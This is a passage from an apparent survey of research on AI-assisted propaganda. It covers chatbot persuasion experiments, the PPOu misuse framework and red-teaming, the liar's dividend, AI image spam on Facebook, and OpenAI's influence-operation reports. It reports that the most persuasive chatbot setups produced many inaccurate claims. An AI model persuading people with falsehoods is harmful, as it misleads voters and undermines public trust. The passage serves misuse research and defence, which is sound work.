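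Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training computation would add 1.6 points. Later adjustments to a model mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict persuasiveness and used it to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore doesn't need the largest models. Size seems to matter even less for single messages. In a summary of another study, Bocconi University reported that small models can already match human writers.

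The 2023 report had left open how much tailoring a message to its reader would help. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, tailoring added about 0.4 points on average and never more than one. Filling the conversation with factual claims was the most effective approach, even though it made the models less accurate. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods may have been a by-product, because instructing a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

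Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points, while a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. An earlier study had found no significant difference between human and AI persuasion. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The video advertisement lasted a minute at most, while a typical conversation had seven turns, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

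All of these studies measured opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, also measured behaviour. In their second experiment, British adults who talked with a chatbot about a real petition were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had discussed a neutral topic. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter a name and email address.

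The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The researchers compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. But they also found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An experiment like Goldstein's, which measures only agreement, would not detect this increase in signatures, and influence operations often try to mobilize people who are already sympathetic.

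Researchers paid people to take part in these experiments, but a propagandist has to find an audience, and success at that varies enormously. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. By that reasoning, a propagandist gains much less from a model that writes a slightly better article than from a way to get the article read.

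A general warning may also be a simple defence against AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion (2026)* describes experiments in which participants saw such a warning before talking to a persuasive chatbot. An operation that conceals its use of AI would not warn people, so a platform or school would have to.

### From persuasive text to likely misuse

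Propagandists may have little use for a persuasive model if they already have something cheaper or better. To help researchers judge how likely a misuse is, Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, proposed three questions about an AI system X and a malicious use Y:

- Plausibility: can X do Y at all?
- Performance: how well can X do Y?
- Observed use: do people use X to do Y in the real world?

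The framework covers only the likelihood of misuse. CSET's 2025 brief summarising it leaves the severity of the harm to other research. Although Sastry worked at OpenAI, the paper warns that AI companies may be tempted to underplay risks or test too little, and considers having outside bodies oversee the testing.

Researchers first have to choose a technology and a misuse to assess, so they can't assess a misuse that nobody has thought of. Both should be specific. In Goldstein's experiment, the technology is GPT-3 and the misuse is writing English-language news articles for a covert foreign campaign. Using a chatbot to argue with voters is a different misuse and requires separate evidence.

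Companies usually test plausibility through red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get a system to do something harmful. Other AI systems can help by generating large numbers of test cases. Developers can do this before releasing a model, but a failed attempt proves little, because a better prompt, extra training or additional tools might have succeeded. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. The problem hardly arises for written propaganda, since 16 of GPT-3's 18 articles made the intended claim. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, which used newer models, the researchers recorded only one conversation in which a chatbot declined to argue its assigned side.

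Performance tests include standard sets of questions, experiments with people and estimates of cost. A model may do well on a standard test because it saw the answers in training. Experiments are more realistic, but ethical limits apply, since researchers cannot give a new model to a Russian troll farm to study its effects. One field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry cite closely resembled a real attack. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, who replied to AI-written letters only slightly less often than to human-written ones.

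A performance test should also measure marginal uplift, or how much an AI system adds to what a bad actor could already do with other tools. Goldstein and Sastry illustrate this with a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise worried policymakers, but nobody had checked whether the students could have found the same information with a search engine. Later studies that made such comparisons gave a less clear picture of the risk.

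Goldstein's propaganda experiment compared GPT-3's articles with articles from real campaigns. Without human help, GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive, so any advantage had to come from cost, speed or fluent English. A cost advantage looks likely, because 16 of the 18 GPT-3 articles (89%) were usable, and Musser estimated that a model would start to save money on tweets once 25% of its output was usable.

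The uplift also depends on what the propagandist was doing before. DC Weekly's operators had been copying articles, which takes almost no effort, so GPT-3 can't have saved them much work. It gave them original wording that investigators could not find with a text search, and it let them slant stories from mainstream outlets. An experiment that compares AI only with human writers would not measure either benefit.

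Evidence of observed use comes from databases of incidents and from methods that Goldstein and Lohn had already compared, such as monitoring by AI companies. Goldstein and Sastry suggest recording who used the system, for what and how often. Predictions about who will misuse a technology, and how, can be badly wrong. In the 1980s, US officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

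For AI-written propaganda, the DC Weekly case settles the first two points. The site's operators used GPT-3 to select and rewrite news, and they worked for a Russian operation. But one site is little evidence of how often others do the same. Estimating that requires a wider record of campaigns, which will still miss many careful operators, as Goldstein and Lohn warned. Past use is also an uncertain guide to future use, because people who ignored one model may adopt the next.

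Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that real assessments rarely go through the stages in order and that some uncertainty will always remain. They wrote mainly about people using AI systems and gave little attention to AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. An agent could write articles, run the accounts that share them, and adjust both based on the response. To measure its marginal uplift, researchers would have to compare it with a whole propaganda team, including the people who build an audience. They could not do that with an experiment in which respondents read one article.

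## Elections, Facebook spam and observed campaigns, 2024 to 2026

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in elections in 2023 and 2024, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*. In the United States, commentators predicted the country's first "AI election" and, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, worried that deepfakes (realistic AI-generated media showing things that never happened) would leave voters unable to tell truth from fiction. Goldstein also studied the reverse problem, in which politicians call genuine recordings fake.

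### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once people know that fakes are common. *CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting political deepfakes, cites a news report about one possible case, in which President Trump said a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI-generated after his team had indicated that it was real.

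Goldstein and Andrew Lohn wrote about the liar's dividend in a 2024 essay for the Brennan Center, *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*. According to CSET's summary, they asked what a politician would expect to gain from such a lie. A simple calculation shows which factors matter. Suppose voters will believe the lie with probability *p*. Compared with saying nothing, a successful lie gains the politician *B*, and a failed one costs *C*. Lying pays if:

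pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C)

If a failed lie would hurt the politician four times as much as a successful one would help, the politician should lie only if the chance of success is above 80%. More realistic fakes raise that chance by making the excuse more plausible.

Goldstein and Lohn found no complete solution, but they recommended norms against these lies, technology to verify where content came from, and efforts to make the public more discerning. In the calculation, a norm raises *C* if parties and voters punish politicians who break it. The other two measures lower *p*. Provenance technology depends on AI companies and platforms to attach and display the records. Journalists can help the public by checking denials before repeating them.

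Provenance records can also help a liar dismiss a genuine recording that lacks one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a problem of inference and defines it as the doubt that remains about a genuine recording. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 damaging recordings are fake. If no recordings carry a cryptographic signature, a genuine one is 90% credible and the dividend is 10%. If 81 of the 90 genuine recordings are signed and none of the fakes are, the dividend on signed recordings falls to zero, but the unsigned ones now consist of 9 genuine recordings and 10 fakes. An unsigned genuine recording, such as one a bystander might make on an old phone, is then only 47% credible, and the dividend on it rises to 53%.

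A good detector could reduce that doubt. If it caught 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine recordings, an unsigned recording that passed would be about 90% credible again. But according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, detectors have proved unreliable in real disputes, and experts sometimes cannot tell whether a recording is authentic.

### Experiments on false denials

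In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) used five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether these lies work. Participants read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which a politician had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. The four politicians, two from each party, no longer held office. Some participants then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

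The researchers compared text and video in February 2021 and again in November 2022. The table gives the change in support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with making no response.

| Politician's false claim | After a written report | After a video |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasised uncertainty | +0.19 (2021), +0.24 (2022) | No significant increase |
| Blamed opponents | +0.15 (2021), +0.21 (2022) | No significant increase (2021), +0.14 (2022) |

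In 2021, about 44% of those who read a written report and saw no response from the politician said they would not support the politician. That fell to 32% to 34% among those who saw the politician falsely claim the report was misinformation. The false claims also earned more support than an apology. They did at least as well as a plain denial that did not mention misinformation, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on people knowing about fakes.

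The lies did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so some participants may have cared less about the truth than about having a reason to keep supporting the politician. Trust in the media did not generally fall either. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain, which is a reason to ask journalists to check such claims quickly.

The video results are reassuring, but participants watched the videos before the public could easily generate convincing footage from a written prompt. Even then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. The wording may also have mattered, because saying that someone fabricated a video is bolder than saying that a story is untrue.

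Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find that politicians benefited from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. In early 2024 they showed a German sample of 182 people, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either a false claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the false claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The false claim also made participants more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video.

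That second change accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership scores. Much of the rest may have come from the apology, since a politician who apologises for being drunk has confirmed the accusation. The experiment had no group that saw no response, so it cannot show whether lying is better than silence. The participants also had no stake in American state politics, whereas voters may already have strong views about a politician's honesty.

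A case from Sudan suggests that a known liar may gain little by claiming that a real recording is fake. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that an authentic recording of him was AI-generated and pointed out how easy it had become to imitate a voice. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), many people who replied to his post distrusted his claim, cited his bad reputation and called for accountability, though people who reply to a politician's post are not a representative sample.

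Someone other than the person in a recording can also falsely claim that it is fake. During the 2024 US campaign, someone argued in a viral post that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake because her plane did not reflect the people. The Atlantic Council (2024) explained that the plane was angled away from them. The claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own pictures, but a recorded private conversation rarely has so many witnesses.

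### AI images on Facebook

While attention was on elections, AI-generated images were reaching huge audiences on Facebook, often with no political message. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 Facebook Pages (public profiles for businesses and other organisations) that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images without being open about their origin.

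The researchers first searched CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking public posts, for captions that many Pages had copied, such as "Made it with my own hands". They then looked at related Pages, followed up complaints from users, and checked images that Facebook recommended to them. To decide whether images were AI-generated, they looked for errors, such as a third hand, and for long runs of pictures in the same style. One Page, for example, posted batches of children with wooden sculptures, then women with cakes, then children with cars made from rocks.

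As of April 2024, the Pages had a median of 81,000 followers and a mean of 146,681. Their images received hundreds of millions of exposures. One picture of a kitchen had 40 million views and was among Facebook's most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023. Another image, of Jesus as a crab worshipped by other crabs, drew 209,000 reactions. Many commenters seemed to think the more realistic pictures were real, and some congratulated children shown in AI-generated images on their paintings.

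DiResta and Goldstein classified a Page as spam if it frequently posted low-effort content and either used clickbait to send people to an outside website or gained followers in suspicious ways. Spam Pages often put a link to a website full of advertisements in the first comment under an image. They classified a Page as a scam if its operators had deceived followers by taking over or trading the Page, lied about who they were, or sold fake products. Scam Pages might advertise an object that existed only in the picture, while apparently fake users asked interested commenters for personal details. A third group posted many AI images but showed no clear evidence of manipulation.

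Some operators used stolen Pages that already had followers. Rock the Nation USA was a touring band's Page with about 9,400 followers until December 2023, when it became "Life Nature" and began posting AI-generated images. It gained more than 300,000 followers in about a week. The band's booking agent said someone had hacked the Page. In all, 50 of the 125 Pages had changed their names, though a name change does not prove theft.

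Facebook's recommendations probably gave these Pages much of their reach. Posts from sources that users had not chosen to follow rose from 8% of Feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. After the researchers clicked on some AI images, Facebook showed them more AI images on unrelated subjects. They suspected that the system promoted whatever was likely to attract engagement. But they could not inspect the system, and the Feed figures cover all content, so their evidence doesn't show how many of the Pages' views came from recommendations.

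Meta announced during the study that it would label AI images it could detect, but DiResta and Goldstein found only one image marked as false, after the fact-checking group Congo Check had examined it. Dozens of similar images were unmarked. They asked platforms to improve detection and test different kinds of label, because a system that misses many fakes or flags genuine photographs could itself do harm. They also recommended public education and more research on how people misuse AI images in practice. Meta said it had acted against inauthentic behaviour and reduced the distribution of the clickbait websites.

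Money seems to have been the main motive, as it was for the fake LinkedIn salespeople the pair had studied in 2022. A website with ads earns money from visits whether or not visitors believe the picture that brought them there. But DiResta and Goldstein did not interview any operators, and some may have wanted only an audience. They described some of the creators as innocuous in *From Shrimp Jesus to fake self-portraits*, an article written with Abhiram Reddy for The Conversation. The sample also favours careless, English-language Pages, so it cannot show how common the practice was on Facebook as a whole.

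Spammers can show researchers techniques that propagandists may adopt later. In 2016, Macedonian teenagers used sensational political stories to earn advertising revenue, months before "fake news" became a major public concern. A propagandist could build an audience with harmless pictures, as spammers do, and then post political material, although the Facebook study did not find a Page that had done so.

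### OpenAI's first report on influence operations

In May 2024 OpenAI published its first report on covert propagandists who had used its products. It had found five networks, including operators from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models for tasks such as writing comments in several languages and turning news articles into Facebook posts. Michigan Public reported OpenAI's finding that the operators produced more material with fewer errors but did not reach large audiences. Some of the little genuine engagement they got came from users pointing out that the posts were fake.

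Goldstein and DiResta responded in MIT Technology Review's *Propagandists are using AI too*. They argued that AI makes it cheaper to produce content and run interactive accounts, but that a campaign still needs someone to distribute its message. Real influencers with large followings often do this, and some governments secretly hire them. At the time, Goldstein and DiResta thought influential real accounts had far more potential for impact than AI-powered fakes.

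Goldstein and DiResta praised OpenAI for discussing impact, but they wanted outsiders to be able to check its conclusions. OpenAI had released only summaries and selected examples, which reveal little about the posts it left out. They asked it to share more of the operators' content and behaviour with researchers. Social media companies had shared similar data before. Twitter used to release datasets of posts from state-linked accounts, and Meta kept a research archive of removed networks. Access to this material would let researchers test a company's judgment that a campaign had failed.

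Researchers could also combine these disclosures with public databases of AI incidents to track how misuse changes. This would help with the observed-use stage of the framework that Goldstein and Sastry published the same year.

### Are the fears exaggerated?

Goldstein and DiResta have tried to "rightsize" the threat. They wrote that "just because a campaign uses AI does not mean it will sway public opinion", and argued that telling voters that trolls are behind every post, or that a badly run influence campaign decided an election, can itself reduce trust in democracy. But they also thought it would be a mistake for platforms to stop looking for these networks and let them build audiences. They pointed to a network in Bangladesh, apparently linked to a political party, that had 3.4 million followers across 98 pages when Meta disrupted it.

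Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier went further in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), arguing that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that misinformation was already plentiful and most people saw little of it because they did not seek it out, so cheaper production would add to a supply that already exceeded demand. Better quality would add little because crude falsehoods already served their purpose, and there was little evidence that personalised messages worked well. After the elections, Simon and Altay concluded in their Knight First Amendment Institute paper that other factors, including politicians' willingness to lie, had largely overshadowed AI's influence on national results.

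Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan came to a similar view in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. They judged that people could have made content similar to the deceptive cases cheaply without AI, for example by editing a video or hiring an actor. This is an argument about marginal uplift. If a propagandist could have achieved the same effect with ordinary editing software, removing the AI tool would not have protected voters.

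The best reply to these arguments is that they apply more to single fakes and national results than to propagandists' other uses of AI. A language model may help an operator run more accounts or keep a false news site looking active, even if its posts are no better than a human's. A collection of known deepfakes also misses fakes that nobody exposed, and it cannot measure how often politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fake. AI has also changed since 2024, and chatbots have outperformed campaign advertisements in experiments, though propagandists would have to get voters to talk to them.

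Campaigns that companies have exposed since 2024 support the sceptics' doubts about the reach of AI-assisted influence operations more than their doubts about how much operators use AI. In June 2025, GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* described Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to write social media posts and then performance reviews about that work for their bosses. Another Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write marketing materials. These uses make an organisation more efficient but do not make its propaganda more convincing.

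By 2026, operators were automating more of their work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media platforms and manage interactions there. Some used invented personas, including Chinese immigrants, to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. OpenAI also described "Data Center Bandwagon", a likely Chinese campaign that produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI said there was little evidence that the activity had influenced any real policy discussion.

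Records of what operators asked ChatGPT to produce do not show whether readers changed their minds. The Clemson study of Storm-1516 comes closer because it tracked Google searches related to the campaign's stories, but someone who searches for a rumour may be looking for a reason to reject it.
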